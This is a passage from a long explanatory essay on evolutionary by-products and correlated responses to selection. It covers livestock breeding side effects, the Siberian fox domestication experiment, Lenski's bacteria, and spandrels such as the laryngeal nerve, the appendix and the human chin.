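If the breeder also selects against fatness at half that strength, β becomes (1, −0.5). Weight then rises by 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3, and fatness changes by 0.2 − 0.2 = 0. This prevents the side effect but gives up a quarter of the gain in weight. It works because the correlation is imperfect. If r_g were 1, keeping fatness constant would also keep weight constant.

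Over much longer periods, covariance between traits seems to affect the direction of evolution more than its speed. *The macroevolutionary consequences of phenotypic integration* (Goswami, Smaers and colleagues, 2014) confirmed in simulations that covariance can change both the direction and the size of a response to selection, but found that it had little influence on how fast the skulls of living carnivores had evolved. The G matrix also changes as variants spread or disappear, which limits long-run forecasts based on it (see the later section on prediction).

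### The Price equation

Both formulas rest on assumptions about how traits pass from parent to offspring. In 1970 George Price published an equation that needs no such assumptions, because it only describes which individuals left offspring and what those offspring were like.

In the simplest case, each offspring has one parent. Let z be a parent's trait value, w its number of offspring, and d the difference between its offspring's average value and its own. The average among all the offspring is the sum of w(z + d) over the parents, divided by the sum of w. Dividing both sums by the number of parents turns this into [E(wz) + E(wd)] / w̄, where E means the average over parents and w̄ is the average number of offspring. Subtracting the parents' average, z̄, gives the change:

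Δz̄ = [E(wz) − w̄z̄] / w̄ + E(wd) / w̄

The expression in the first bracket is by definition the covariance of w and z, so the equation becomes:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(wd) / w̄

The first term is the selection term. It is positive if parents with high values leave more offspring. The second is the transmission term, which is the average difference between offspring and their parents. Four imaginary water fleas that reproduce by cloning are enough to show both:

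| Mother | Length (mm) | Dark spots | Daughters | Daughters' average length (mm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.4 | 2 | 0 | – |
| B | 1.6 | 3 | 1 | 1.6 |
| C | 1.8 | 3 | 1 | 1.8 |
| D | 2.0 | 4 | 2 | 1.9 |

The mothers average 1.7 mm and have an average of one daughter each. E(wz) is (0 + 1.6 + 1.8 + 4.0) / 4 = 1.85, so the selection term is 1.85 − 1.7 = 0.15. Only D's daughters differ from their mother. The two average 0.1 mm less than she does, so the transmission term is −0.2 / 4 = −0.05. The terms add up to a rise of 0.10 mm, which matches the four daughters' average of 1.8 mm.

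The same calculation works for spots. If daughters have exactly as many spots as their mothers, the selection term is (0 + 3 + 3 + 8) / 4 − 3 = 0.5, and the average rises from 3 spots to 3.5. But the spots may not have affected reproduction. Large water fleas may happen to have more spots, or D may have reproduced more by chance. The selection term measures how closely a trait goes with reproduction, whatever the reason, so a large value does not show that selection favoured the trait for its own effects. The derivation also does not require living things, and a later section describes its use on language models.

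### Side effects in farm animals

Breeders have produced the clearest record of correlated responses, because they know what they selected for and what they wanted. In *Undesirable side effects of selection for high production efficiency in farm animals*, Rauw, Kanis and colleagues (1998) concluded that highly productive animals appear to be at greater risk of behavioural, physiological and immunological problems. A common explanation is that an animal has limited resources, so genes that direct more of them to milk or muscle leave less for fertility, movement and fighting disease. *The impact of genetic selection for increased milk yield on the welfare of dairy cows* adds that more feed can postpone this trade-off, but only until resources run short again.

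Later reviews describe similar problems. *Unintended consequences of selection for increased production on the health and welfare of livestock* (Van Marle-Köster and Visser, 2021) lists poor fertility, lameness and mastitis, an udder infection, as reasons farmers cull animals early. *Immune response from a resource allocation perspective* cites a meta-analysis in which selecting chickens for faster growth had a large negative effect on immune function. It also describes an experiment in which a fast-growing line was more susceptible to Marek's disease, a viral infection, than a slow-growing one.

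The side effects are better established than their explanation. Douhard, Douhard and colleagues (2021), in *How much energetic trade‐offs limit selection?*, point out that productivity often has a negative genetic correlation with health or fertility even where feed is plentiful. They suggest that animals may then be limited by the time they need to take in and process energy. A breeder can predict a side effect from the genetic correlation (r_g) without knowing its cause, but whether better feeding would help depends on that cause.

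Side effects also depend on exactly which trait the breeder selects. In a count of poultry and rodent experiments cited by Eisen (2007), about 90% of those that selected for body mass or growth rate reduced fitness, increased body fat or did both. Only 15% of those that selected for feed efficiency had an unfavourable result. Roberts, in *Side Effects of Selection in Laboratory Animals*, suggests a reason for the extra fat in mice. Selection for early growth favours a large appetite at an age when mice put on little fat. The appetite stays large after muscle growth slows, so the older mice get fat.

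Hens that share a cage may peck one another to death. A breeder who selects hens only for their own egg production ignores this harm, and may be picking birds that do well at their cagemates' expense. *Group Selection for Adaptation to Multiple-Hen Cages* (1996) reports an experiment in which the poultry geneticist William Muir selected whole families instead of individuals. He housed each family together, with untrimmed beaks, and kept or rejected it as a group. Annual mortality fell from 68% in the second generation to 8.8% in the fourth, about the same as for unselected hens living alone. Yearly egg production per hen housed rose from 91 to 237, largely because far more hens survived.

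Whether pecking is an unselected trait under the older method depends on how aggression is linked to laying. If an aggressive hen lays more because she keeps others away from the food, then selecting the best layers favours her aggression directly. The breeder doesn't want the aggression, but it raises her score, as in objective gaming. If some genes raise both laying and aggression, the aggression is a by-product. Muir's method works either way, because a cage that loses many hens lays few eggs.

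Breeders could correct side effects like these because the traits were easy to observe and they had records on large numbers of related animals, which let them estimate the genetic correlations. The correlations turned out to be imperfect. For example, fast-growing broilers (chickens raised for meat) tend to walk badly, but *The Impacts of Climate Change Mitigation Strategies on Animal Welfare* reports that some individuals grow fast and walk well, so breeders might in time improve both traits. In 1943, the geneticist Lanoy Hazel worked out how to combine several traits into one score, which amounts to choosing β in the equation above.

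Dairy breeders were nevertheless slow to act. According to Groen Kennisnet, a Dutch agricultural knowledge site, the decline in fertility became apparent around 2000, and breeders then gave less weight to milk and more to other traits. Van Marle-Köster and Visser blame older breeding goals that concentrated on growth and neglected fertility and health. The theory needed to predict the problem had existed for more than half a century, but breeders can't give weight to a trait that nobody records, and they may not want to if it means giving up some milk.

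### The Siberian foxes

In livestock, both the selected trait and its side effects mostly concern how the body uses energy. A more surprising claim is that selection on behaviour alone can change an animal's coat, ears and tail. The main evidence comes from an experiment on silver foxes that the Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began in Siberia in 1959 and Lyudmila Trut later led. In *The silver fox domestication experiment*, Dugatkin (2018) writes that the experiment aimed to study domestication in real time, with the change from wolves to dogs particularly in mind.

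Darwin noticed that domestic mammals share features that their wild relatives lack, such as patchy coats and drooping ears. Biologists now call these features the domestication syndrome. Belyaev thought that selecting for tameness would change the systems that control hormones and brain chemistry (Trut, 1999, *Early Canid Domestication*). Those changes could affect how the whole animal develops, which would be pleiotropy on a large scale.

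Belyaev started with 30 male and 100 female silver foxes from fur farms, and his team bred from those that showed the least fear of a human hand in the cage. *Geometric morphometric investigation of craniofacial morphological change in domesticated silver foxes* (Kistner, Zink and colleagues, 2021) reports that about 5% of males and 20% of females became parents in each generation, which corresponds to a selection intensity of about 1.7. Within eight to ten generations, foxes in the tame line whined and wagged their tails when people approached, and reports of floppy ears and curled tails soon followed.

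Lord, Larson and colleagues traced the origins of the experimental foxes in *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* (2019; in print 2020). Breeders on Prince Edward Island in Canada had kept fox farms since the 1880s, and in 1928 a promoter of the fur trade supplied 65 pairs to start farms in Russia. DNA from 24 of the experimental foxes traced entirely to Canadian foxes. The Canadian breeders had deliberately selected for white markings, and photographs from the 1920s show that their foxes were unusually friendly with people.

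Lord and colleagues then set three conditions for counting a trait as a result of selection for tameness. The trait must appear, or quickly become more common, when that selection begins. It must be significantly more common in the selected population. And within that population, tamer individuals must be more likely to have it. They found no trait that met all three. Their figures for the foxes, for which the original reports gave no tests of statistical significance, include these:

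| Trait | Tame line | Unselected line | First described in |
|---|---|---|---|
| White spotting | 12% | 1% | Canadian farm foxes |
| Curled tail | 9% | 1% | The tame line |
| Brown mottling | 0.45% | 0.09% | Canadian farm foxes |
| Ears slow to stand up | 0.23% | 0.17% | Canadian farm foxes |

The Canadian history refutes the popular story that wild foxes became dog-like from nothing. It is weaker evidence against a correlated response, which acts on variation that already exists. A trait that was rare in Canada could still have become common in Siberia because it shares genes with tameness. The figures are more informative, since floppy ears, perhaps the best-known feature of the tame foxes, are barely more common in the tame line than in the other. Selection this intense would gradually expose even a weak genetic correlation between tameness and floppy ears, so the two are probably almost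 uncorrelated genetically in these foxes.

White spotting and curled tails became much more common, but Lord and colleagues argue that chance could explain this in such small populations. A rough calculation supports their argument. If a fox needs two copies of one variant to have spots, an increase in spotted foxes from 1% to 12% would mean that the variant's frequency rose from 10% to about 35%. With an effective population size of 50, drift over 40 generations would typically move a variant that starts at 10% by about 17 percentage points, so a rise of 25 points would not be surprising. However, Kistner and colleagues note that the team periodically crossed the tame line with foxes from other farms to limit drift, so the effective size may have been larger.

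These figures compare only one tame line with one unselected line, so they cannot show whether tameness and spotting are linked. Testing the third condition, whether tamer foxes within the tame line are more likely to have spots, would help. Nobody had reported this for the foxes, but Lord and colleagues cite a genetic study of rats selected for tameness in which white spotting and reduced fear were not associated.

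The evidence that selection for tameness changed the foxes' skulls and teeth is mixed. Kistner and colleagues measured 73 skulls and found that tame and unselected foxes differed only slightly, while both differed about three times as much from wild Canadian foxes. Wild foxes had about 7% more room for the brain, relative to skull size. Most of the change in the skull therefore came from something both farmed lines shared, such as earlier breeding or life in cages, rather than from Belyaev's selection. *Dental size reduction in the domesticated fox*, however, compared about 50 foxes each from the tame line, the unselected line and a line bred for aggression, and found significantly smaller teeth in the tame line in almost every comparison.

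Several published replies disputed the critique. In *Defining the Domestication Syndrome*, Wright and colleagues (2020) accepted some of the points about the foxes' origins but thought the three conditions were so strict that they excluded features shared by nearly all domestic animals. Zeder (2020) also criticized the evaluation in *Straw Foxes*. Lord, Larson and Karlsson answered Wright and colleagues in *Brain Size Does Not Rescue Domestication Syndrome*, objecting that many comparisons of domestic and wild animals use the wrong wild species. For example, one study of brain size compared alpacas with guanacos, although alpacas descend from vicuñas.

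Part of this dispute is about what "domestication syndrome" should mean. If it means only that domestic animals tend to look alike, Wright and colleagues may be right, because farm life could favour the same features in many species. Whether selection for tameness also changes other traits is a causal question, and the strict conditions are reasonable for answering it. On present evidence from the tame foxes, selection on one behaviour changes related behaviour and physiology. The tame foxes had lower levels of stress hormones than unselected foxes, for instance, and they have a longer breeding season, perhaps because they are less stressed. The evidence that selection for tameness also changed their coats and tails is suggestive at best.

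### Lenski's bacteria

The fox experiment would have been far more convincing with a dozen tame lines. If spots had spread in eleven of them, chance would be a poor explanation. Richard Lenski's experiment with the bacterium *Escherichia coli* has this kind of replication.

In 1988 Lenski started twelve populations from nearly identical bacteria. Each lives in a flask with glucose as its only usable food, except for one population that later evolved to use citrate as well. Every day, someone moves 1% of each population into fresh medium, where it grows a hundredfold in about 6.6 generations. The laboratory freezes samples every 500 generations, so researchers can revive ancestors and compare them directly with their descendants. The bacteria do not exchange genes, so when a beneficial mutation spreads, every other mutation in the cell where it arose spreads with it.

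The ancestor could live on many foods besides glucose. In *The Population Genetics of Ecological Specialization in Evolving Escherichia coli Populations* (2000), Cooper and Lenski reported that the populations had lost the ability to use many of these foods after 20,000 generations. The cause could be antagonistic pleiotropy, in which a mutation that helps growth on glucose harms growth on another food, or mutation accumulation, in which harmless damage to unused genes builds up by chance or by hitchhiking, as in the vitamin C gene.

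The two explanations predict different patterns across the twelve populations:

- If pleiotropy is responsible, the same abilities should disappear in most populations, and mainly early on, when beneficial mutations are spreading fastest.
- If mutations accumulate, different populations should lose different abilities, at a steady rate. Populations with high mutation rates should lose far more than the rest.

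Several of the populations had evolved much higher mutation rates, so Cooper and Lenski could test the last prediction. They found no significant difference between these populations and the others, and most of the losses had come early. They concluded that pleiotropy was the more important cause.

The clearest case is ribose, a sugar that all twelve populations lost the ability to use within 2,000 generations. Cooper and colleagues (2001) found that the ribose genes sit next to a mobile piece of DNA that causes them to be deleted unusually often, in about 5 of every 100,000 cells per generation. At that rate, mutation alone would give each population about a 10% chance of losing the genes within 2,000 generations, and the chance of all twelve losing them would be less than one in a trillion. But competition experiments showed that cells without the genes also grew 1 to 2% better on glucose,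 which is enough for selection to spread the deletion quickly. The parallel loss therefore came from selection together with a high mutation rate.

In *Metabolic Erosion Primarily Through Mutation Accumulation, and Not Tradeoffs*, Leiby and Marx (2014) challenged the general conclusion. The earlier study had used a dye that changes colour when bacteria respire, but respiration is not the same as growth. Leiby and Marx instead measured growth rates in samples from 20,000 and 50,000 generations. Growth on many of the unused foods had declined little or even improved, and the serious losses occurred mostly in populations with high mutation rates.

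This is roughly what we would expect if mutations simply accumulated. At the bacteria's normal mutation rate, roughly one in ten billion per DNA letter per generation, a 1,000-letter gene has about a 0.5% chance of acquiring even one such mutation in 50,000 generations. At a rate a hundred times higher, the chance is about 40%. Accumulation can therefore wear down unused abilities in populations with high mutation rates, but would barely have begun to do so in the others.

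The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. The loss of the ability to use ribose is a well-supported example of an early loss that selection drove in every population, while the later, more uneven losses seem to result from accumulated mutations. How many of the other early losses were real depends on whether respiration or growth is the better measure, and growth seems closer to what matters for a bacterium. Losses driven by selection are also easier to predict than those caused by accumulated mutations. Anyone starting a thirteenth population on glucose could confidently expect it to lose the ability to use ribose within a few thousand generations. If it later evolved a high mutation rate, they could expect it to lose other abilities too, but could not predict which ones.

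## By-products of body structure and leftovers from ancestors

Breeders estimate genetic correlations by comparing relatives that differ. This method doesn't work for a feature that practically every member of a species shares, such as the route of a nerve, so biologists have to rely on anatomy, embryos, fossils and related species instead. They have often disagreed about how to use this evidence. Much of the disagreement goes back to Gould and Lewontin's 1979 paper, which gave by-products their other name, spandrels.

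### The spandrels of San Marco

The paper begins with St Mark's Cathedral in Venice, where a great dome rests on four round arches. Wherever two arches meet at a right angle, they leave a tapering triangular space called a spandrel. Each of the four spandrels contains a mosaic. An evangelist sits in the wide upper part, and below him a man representing a biblical river pours water into the narrow end. Any dome set on four arches leaves these spaces, and the artists fitted their pictures to them so well that a visitor might think the spaces were made to hold the pictures.

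Gould and Lewontin thought that biologists often made the visitor's mistake. They compared such biologists to Dr Pangloss, a character in Voltaire's *Candide* who believes that noses exist to carry spectacles. These biologists, they argued, explain every trait as the best design for some job. If a trait falls short of the best design, they call it a trade-off with other traits, and so never seriously consider any cause except selection.

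They listed five alternatives:

1. Chance may fix a variant that selection did not favour.
2. A trait may change because selection acts on something else. Some mites, flies and beetles that feed on short-lived fungi reproduce while they are still larvae. Selection favoured rapid reproduction, and the females' larval bodies came with it.
3. Selection and good design can occur separately. A mutation that doubles the number of eggs will spread even if food is so scarce that no more young survive than before. Conversely, a coral's shape may suit the local current simply because the current moulds the coral as it grows.
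4. Several designs may work equally well. *Cerion* land snails on windy coasts in the Bahamas have white, thick, squat shells, but there are two developmental routes to whiteness, two to thickness and three to squatness. All 12 combinations exist, and history probably explains which one a particular island has.
5. A trait may be useful now but consist of parts that exist for other reasons. If selection turned out to favour blushing, that would still not explain why blood is red.

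Gould and Lewontin also claimed that constraints can matter more than selection in determining which way a body evolves. *Evolutionary Developmental Biology and Human Language Evolution* uses *constraint* broadly, for anything that prevents selection from fully optimising a trait for its function. Some constraints come from ancestry. Humans, for example, walk upright with a body plan that mostly evolved for walking on four legs. Others come from development, because a mutation that alters an early step in an embryo usually disrupts the later steps that depend on it. Materials and geometry also impose constraints, as with the triangles under the dome.

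The paper's best biological example of a geometric constraint is a pattern of diverging lines on mollusc shells. The German palaeontologist Adolf Seilacher noticed this pattern in many groups of molluscs, as raised ridges, grooves, colours or mineral deposits. In many clams the coloured lines cannot have a visual function, because the animal lives buried in sediment or a thick layer covers the colours. Seilacher also found that the pattern varies much more between individuals where it has no apparent use. In one species that lives on the branches of other animals, the coloured lines serve as camouflage, and individuals look much more alike. Selection tends to make a useful pattern uniform, so high variability in other traits would also be evidence against a function.

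### The charge of storytelling

Gould and Lewontin agreed that many adaptive explanations are correct, but they complained that biologists often accepted one because it was plausible and replaced it with another if it failed.

Gould and Lewontin's main example was an experiment by David Barash on two pairs of mountain bluebirds. While the resident male was away, Barash put a stuffed male near each nest, once before the female laid her eggs and twice after. The returning males attacked the model, and to some extent their own mates, much more the first time. Barash reasoned that a male gains most from preventing adultery before the eggs are laid. Gould and Lewontin pointed out that the males might simply have recognised the dummy by the second visit. Barash could have tested this by showing it to other males for the first time after laying. When Morton and colleagues ran a similar experiment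 with eastern bluebirds, the males never attacked their mates. They suggested that replacement females might be scarcer in that species, and concluded that both sets of results fitted evolutionary theory.

In an older example, the philosopher Herbert Spencer told Francis Galton that the ridges on fingertips obviously protect the delicate openings of the sweat glands between them. Galton replied that the glands open along the tops of the ridges.

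The criticism of these cases seems fair, but replacing one failed adaptive hypothesis with another is fine as long as some result could eventually count against the whole approach. Hypotheses about by-products need testing as well. Gould and Lewontin suggested that the tiny arms of *Tyrannosaurus* came from growth processes that enlarged its head and hind legs. That is speculation until someone checks how these parts scale with one another, which they said was possible. The evolutionary biologist John Maynard Smith, who defended adaptive explanation, thought their paper had helped by forcing his colleagues to provide evidence.

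The same dispute continues in cancer research. Elephants get surprisingly little cancer for animals with so many cells, and many researchers infer that selection gave them special defences against it. In *The Elephant and the Spandrel*, Compton, Ågren and colleagues (2024) argue that selection instead favoured keeping tissues in working order generally, and that resistance to cancer is a by-product. Many of the genes involved have other roles. Mutations in BRCA2 can cause breast cancer, but fungi and plants also have versions of this gene and use them in the cell divisions that precede sexual reproduction, so it did not originate as protection against breast cancer. This does not show why elephants get so little cancer, since selection can put an old gene to a new use. If Compton and colleagues are right, treatments that rejuvenate tissue might also reduce the risk of cancer.

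### Origin and present use

The biologist Alasdair Houston soon challenged the architectural example, pointing out that a curved triangle between a dome and its arches is called a pendentive. Steadman explains in *the spandrels of san marco or rather the pendentives* that true spandrels are the leftover wall areas above an arch, which have no important structural purpose. Pendentives help to hold up the dome.

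The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected that the pendentives were not by-products, because the builders could have supported the dome on brackets or on squinches, which are small arches across the corners. He thought the builders chose pendentives largely for their looks, which would make them more like adaptations. Robert Mark, an engineer who studied historic buildings, replied that Dennett had neglected the technical reasons for choosing them.

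Gould (1997), in *The exaptive excellence of spandrels as a term and prototype*, answered that he and Lewontin had called only two properties of the triangles by-products, their number (four) and their roughly triangular shape. Both follow from the builders' choice to support a dome this way. He added that whether a feature later becomes useful is a separate question from how it arose.

Gould and Dennett can both be right, because whether a feature is necessary depends on what else stays fixed. The four triangles are necessary if the builders use pendentives, but not if they can choose another support. Similarly, a skeleton made mostly of calcium phosphate will be white, but a beetle's skeleton, made largely of chitin, can be black. Anyone who calls a trait a by-product should therefore say what they are treating as fixed.

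In 1982, Gould and the palaeontologist Elisabeth Vrba introduced the word *exaptation* for a trait that selection did not originally shape for its present use. *The Evolution of Exaptation, and How Exaptation Survived Dennett’s Criticism* (Pievani and Sanguettoli, 2020) distinguishes exaptations that once had a different function from those that began with none. Feathers may be an example of the first kind, since they may have kept dinosaurs warm long before any of them flew. The gaps between the skull bones of a newborn mammal make birth easier, but Darwin noted that birds and reptiles, which hatch from eggs, have them too. The gaps most likely came from the way skulls grow, and mammals later benefited from them. Pievani and Sanguettoli also mention a gene that protects Atlantic cod from freezing and evolved from DNA that previously had no function.

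Selection can improve an exaptation, as it probably did with flight feathers. A trait that began as a by-product can also have details that are adaptations. Gould later argued that much of the human mind began as by-products (see the next section).

### A by-product that follows from a function

Researchers can rarely prove that one trait makes another unavoidable, but François, Hemery and colleagues (2015) did so for a trait of cells, under stated assumptions, in *Phenotypic spandrel*.

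T cells, a type of immune cell, have to respond to foreign molecules and ignore the body's own. They detect both through surface receptors, and a molecule that binds to a receptor is called a ligand. Foreign ligands typically stay bound longer. François and colleagues treat binding time, or any similar measure, as the ligand's quality, μ. The body's own ligands are far more numerous, so a T cell must judge quality regardless of quantity, L. It should respond to even a few ligands above some critical quality, μ_c, and ignore any number below it. François and colleagues call this absolute discrimination.

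Researchers had earlier used evolutionary search to find simulated chemical networks that could do this. The evolved networks always had another trait, called antagonism, that the scoring rule did not reward. In antagonism, ligands with a quality just below μ_c do not trigger a response, and they stop the cell from responding to better ligands. Experiments have found the same effect in real immune cells.

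The mathematics shows why. Suppose that the network produces an output T, and that the cell responds when T reaches a threshold, Θ.

1. Just above μ_c the output must exceed Θ, and just below μ_c it must fall short of Θ, for any quantity of ligand. If the output changes smoothly, it must therefore equal Θ exactly at μ_c, whatever the quantity.
2. Start with L₁ ligands of quality μ_c, which give an output of Θ. Add L₂ more of the same quality, and by step 1 the output is still Θ.
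3. Now reduce the quality of the added ligands by a small amount, dμ. Better ligands give a higher output, so the output falls by some positive amount A for each ligand and each unit of quality.

The result is:

T = Θ − A · L₂ · dμ

This is less than Θ, so the cell responds to the first ligands alone but not to the mixture.

In the simplest network that François and colleagues describe, the output is the average quality of all the ligands present. The cell makes receptors at a fixed rate and the ligands use them up, so doubling the number of ligands halves the number of free receptors. If the threshold is 4, the cell responds to 100 ligands of quality 5. If 300 ligands of quality 3 arrive as well, the average falls to 3.5 and the response stops.

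The proof has exceptions. A cell that could detect the single longest binding time would show no antagonism, because its output would not change smoothly. A network in which each ligand has to stay bound through a very long series of chemical steps would also show none. One published model of this kind has 25 steps, but it is not clear that real cells have so many. Antagonism can still occur when discrimination is imperfect and the output at μ_c rises slightly with quantity, as long as the added ligands are far enough below μ_c.

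Someone who knew only what the network had to do could have predicted that it would show antagonism, but not which ligands would cause most of it. In the averaging network, the worst ligands interfere most, but in real T cells, ligands just below the threshold interfere most and the body's own hardly interfere at all. If the body's own ligands interfered strongly, they would prevent any response to an infection. Networks with a few binding steps reproduce the pattern seen in T cells, because very poor ligands fall off before they reach the step that inhibits the response. François and colleagues admit that it is hard to be sure that a trait is a spandrel in nature, because selection may also have acted on antagonism for some other reason.

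### The laryngeal nerve and the blind spot

The by-products people usually cite are parts of the human body, and nobody has derived any of them this rigorously. A common example is the recurrent laryngeal nerve, which carries signals from the brain to the voice box. It runs past the voice box into the chest, loops under a large artery and comes back up the neck. In a giraffe, this detour is roughly four metres long. Popular writers describe it as a mistake no engineer would make.

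The route comes from fish, in which the corresponding nerve passes behind an artery on its short path to a gill. Mammal embryos still form the nerve and artery in much the same arrangement. When the heart moves down into the chest, the artery moves with it and pulls the nerve along. The nerve also supplies the windpipe and gullet, but that doesn't require the fibres for the voice box to take the same detour. In fewer than one person in a hundred, the artery on the right side develops abnormally and the right nerve goes straight to the voice box, but the person can still speak normally.

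The recurrent laryngeal nerve is an adaptation, but its detour through the chest is a by-product of ancestral anatomy. The detour is a small disadvantage. At 50 metres per second, an extra four metres delays a signal by less than a tenth of a second, though it also exposes the nerve to injury and disease in the chest. Someone who knew how the ancestral embryo developed could have predicted the detour in any animal with a long neck. In 2012 the palaeontologist Mathew Wedel used this reasoning to estimate that the nerve was about 28 metres long in the dinosaur *Supersaurus*.

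The blind spot is also a by-product of how an organ develops. The light-sensitive cells of a vertebrate eye lie behind the nerve fibres that carry their signals, so the fibres have to pass through the retina to reach the brain. The blind spot is where they leave the eye, because that part of the retina has no light-sensitive cells. In an octopus the fibres run behind the light-sensitive cells, so it has no blind spot. The difference arises in the embryo, where the vertebrate retina grows out of the brain and the octopus retina develops from the skin.

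The vertebrate arrangement, with the fibres in front, may have advantages. It puts the light-sensitive cells next to a layer that nourishes them and recycles their pigments, and certain cells in the retina guide light past the obstruction. But the gap itself has no known use. It does people little harm, because each eye sees what falls in the other's blind spot. Anyone who knew that the fibres lay in front could have predicted a gap somewhere.

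### Male nipples and goosebumps

Male nipples are probably the clearest by-product of the seven. Pievani and Sanguettoli mention them alongside white bone and red blood. Human embryos begin to form nipples before the testes produce testosterone, so both sexes get them. In the previous section's terms, the genetic correlation between male and female nipples is very high at this stage, so selection for nursing in females also affects males.

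But the link can be broken. In male mice, testosterone destroys the early mammary tissue, so adult males have no nipples. Human males therefore keep theirs partly because selection against them has been weak. Keeping them carries a small risk, since about 1% of breast cancers occur in men, but most of these men are past the usual age for having children. Male nipples have no established function in humans. A biologist who knew that embryos form nipples before their sex hormones differ would have expected males to have them, unless something later removed them.

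Goosebumps are a leftover from furrier ancestors. They appear when tiny muscles pull the hairs upright. In a furry mammal this traps warm air and makes the animal look larger, but most human body hair is too fine to do either. The muscles may still be useful, though. In 2020, Yulia Shwartz, Ya-Chieh Hsu and colleagues reported that in mice the same muscle maintains the connection between a nerve and the stem cells that grow new hair. Cold activates the nerve, so the animal can raise its hair at once and grow more later. It is unclear whether this matters in humans.

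Goosebumps do people practically no harm, so anyone who knew that human ancestors would lose most of their visible hair but keep their hair follicles could have expected the reflex to outlast its main use. It is harder to say how long the reflex will last, because mutations can damage unused traits at very different rates.

### The appendix and wisdom teeth

The human appendix contains a lot of immune tissue, and researchers have proposed that it shelters useful bacteria that can repopulate the gut after severe diarrhoea. Darwin thought it was a useless remnant of the caecum (the pouch where the small intestine joins the large one), which shrank when human ancestors changed their diet. Most people who have had their appendix removed live normally, which seems to support him. But the appendix could have helped people who often had severe diarrhoea, even if it makes little noticeable difference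 where water is clean.

The best evidence against the traditional account, that the appendix is merely what remains when a caecum shrinks, comes from comparing species. If that account were right, the appendix should appear mainly after the caecum has shrunk, and lineages should then tend to lose it. In 2013, Heather Smith, William Parker and colleagues mapped the appendix onto a family tree of 361 mammal species and estimated that it had evolved at least 32 times and disappeared no more than about seven times. A later study of 533 species estimated 29 to 41 origins and at most 12 losses. Neither study found that diet explained where the appendix appeared.

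This makes some function likely, although the number of origins depends on what counts as an appendix. An appendix is more common in species whose caecum tapers or forms a spiral, so part of the pattern may arise because some body plans produce one easily. The second study also found more immune tissue in the caecum of species that have an appendix, which fits an immune function but does not prove that selection for immunity produced the organ.

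The appendix is also the most dangerous of the seven traits. Around 7 to 9% of people in industrial countries get appendicitis, which was often fatal before surgery. If it had killed one person in 200 before they could have children, a variant that removed the appendix without other harm would have had an advantage of 0.5%. That is about a hundred times the level below which drift outweighs selection in a population of 10,000, so drift does not explain why the appendix persisted if it did this much harm. Appendicitis may have been much rarer in the past, the benefit of the appendix may have outweighed the harm, or a suitable mutation may never have arisen. Randolph Nesse and George Williams suggested that a slightly narrower appendix becomes blocked more easily, in which case selection could oppose the small reductions that would eventually remove it.

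Someone who knew the ancestral anatomy could have predicted that a narrow, dead-end tube might become blocked, but not how often this would happen in modern conditions.

People also describe wisdom teeth as leftovers from ancestors with larger jaws. Worldwide, about a quarter of people have at least one impacted wisdom tooth, which lacks room to come through properly. Impacted teeth can cause pain, decay and infection. But wisdom teeth that do come through are useful for chewing, so the problem is usually a lack of space.

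Much of that lack seems to be due to mismatch. Jaws grow partly in response to chewing, and animals raised on soft food develop smaller ones. Tooth size responds much less, so a child who eats soft food can end up with full-sized teeth in a small jaw. *Is the human chin a spandrel?* (von Cramon-Taubadel, Scott and colleagues, 2026) notes that the part of the jaw that holds the teeth has continued to shrink in farming and industrial populations. Over a much longer period, human jaws and teeth have also become smaller through evolution, and slightly under a quarter of people now lack at least one wisdom tooth. But anyone who understood how jaws and teeth grow could have predicted crowding from a change in diet alone.

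### The chin

Humans are the only living primates with a chin, a bony projection at the front of the lower jaw. Researchers have suggested that it strengthens the jaw for chewing, that it resulted from the tongue's forces on the jaw during speech, or that it attracts mates. According to von Cramon-Taubadel and colleagues, none of these ideas has strong support. For instance, a chin reduces strain at the front of the jaw, but it does not prevent the sideways bending that some monkeys' jaws undergo during chewing.

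Gould and Lewontin used the chin as an example of a feature that may not be a single trait. It appears where two regions of growing bone meet, an upper one that contains the teeth and a lower one that forms the base of the jaw. In humans the upper region grows less and the lower one sticks out. Coquerelle, Prados-Frutos and colleagues (2013), in *Short Faces, Big Tongues*, propose that the tongue was involved too. The human face became shorter from front to back, but the tongue did not become relatively smaller, so the jaw had to develop in a way that left room for breathing and swallowing. To investigate this, they compared 34 human infants with 8 chimpanzee fetuses.

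These explanations are compatible with the title of Pampush (2015), *Selection played a role in the evolution of the human chin*, because selection for smaller teeth, for example, could produce a chin without favouring the chin itself. To test whether selection acted on the chin directly, von Cramon-Taubadel and colleagues measured 532 skulls and their jaws from 15 kinds of ape, including humans.

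Their first step was to test for drift. For each branch of the family tree they compared 46 measurements in a descendant with estimates for its ancestor. They combined the differences into one number:

D = (Ne / t) · Δzᵀ W⁻¹ Δz

Here Δz lists the changes in the measurements, Ne is the effective population size and t is the number of generations. W contains the variances and covariances of the measurements within species, scaled down because the measurements are only partly heritable, and is used in place of the genetic matrix G. Under drift alone, D should be about 46, and should fall between 31 and 63 nine times in ten. D was 120 on the branch from the last ancestor shared with chimpanzees to living humans, and 94 even with the lowest estimate of population size. Drift is therefore a poor explanation for the overall change in the skull and jaw.

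To estimate how selection had acted on each measurement, they solved the equation Δz = Gβ from the previous section for β, again using W for G. Nine of the measurements describe the chin region of the jaw. Three of these changed in the same direction as the estimated selection on them. For another three, the estimated selection was not clearly different from zero. The remaining three changed in the opposite direction to the estimated selection, presumably because selection on related parts of the skull and jaw had a larger effect. Von Cramon-Taubadel and colleagues conclude that the chin is largely a by-product of selection for smaller front teeth and of changes to the skull that came with upright walking.

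This is the best evidence so far that the chin is mainly a by-product, but it does not rule out some direct selection. The three measurements that responded to direct selection include the height of the front of the jaw and the length of its tooth-bearing part, which affect how upright the front of the jaw is. The nine measurements also have equivalents in other apes, so they do not isolate the distinctive human projection. The study used no fossils and treats millions of years as one branch, although the chin appears only near the end, in modern humans. Von Cramon-Taubadel and colleagues acknowledge that language may have contributed at that stage.

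In *Keep your chin up* (2026), the University at Buffalo's press release about the study, von Cramon-Taubadel says that the chin evolved "largely by accident". This is true in that selection did not aim for a chin, but it does not mean that the chin arose by chance.

Someone who knew how ape jaws grow, and that the front teeth would shrink, could probably have predicted that the front of the jaw would become more upright. Predicting the full human chin would have been harder, since Neanderthals also descended from early human ancestors with reduced front teeth but lacked the combination of features that defines the chin.

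### Chance, history and foresight

None of these seven examples is good evidence that unwanted traits come from random variation. The mutations behind them were random, as they are for every adaptation, but chance fixation is not the best explanation for any of them. Only the appendix and wisdom teeth do much harm, and neither is clearly an unselected trait, because the appendix probably has a function and most trouble with wisdom teeth comes from small jaws.

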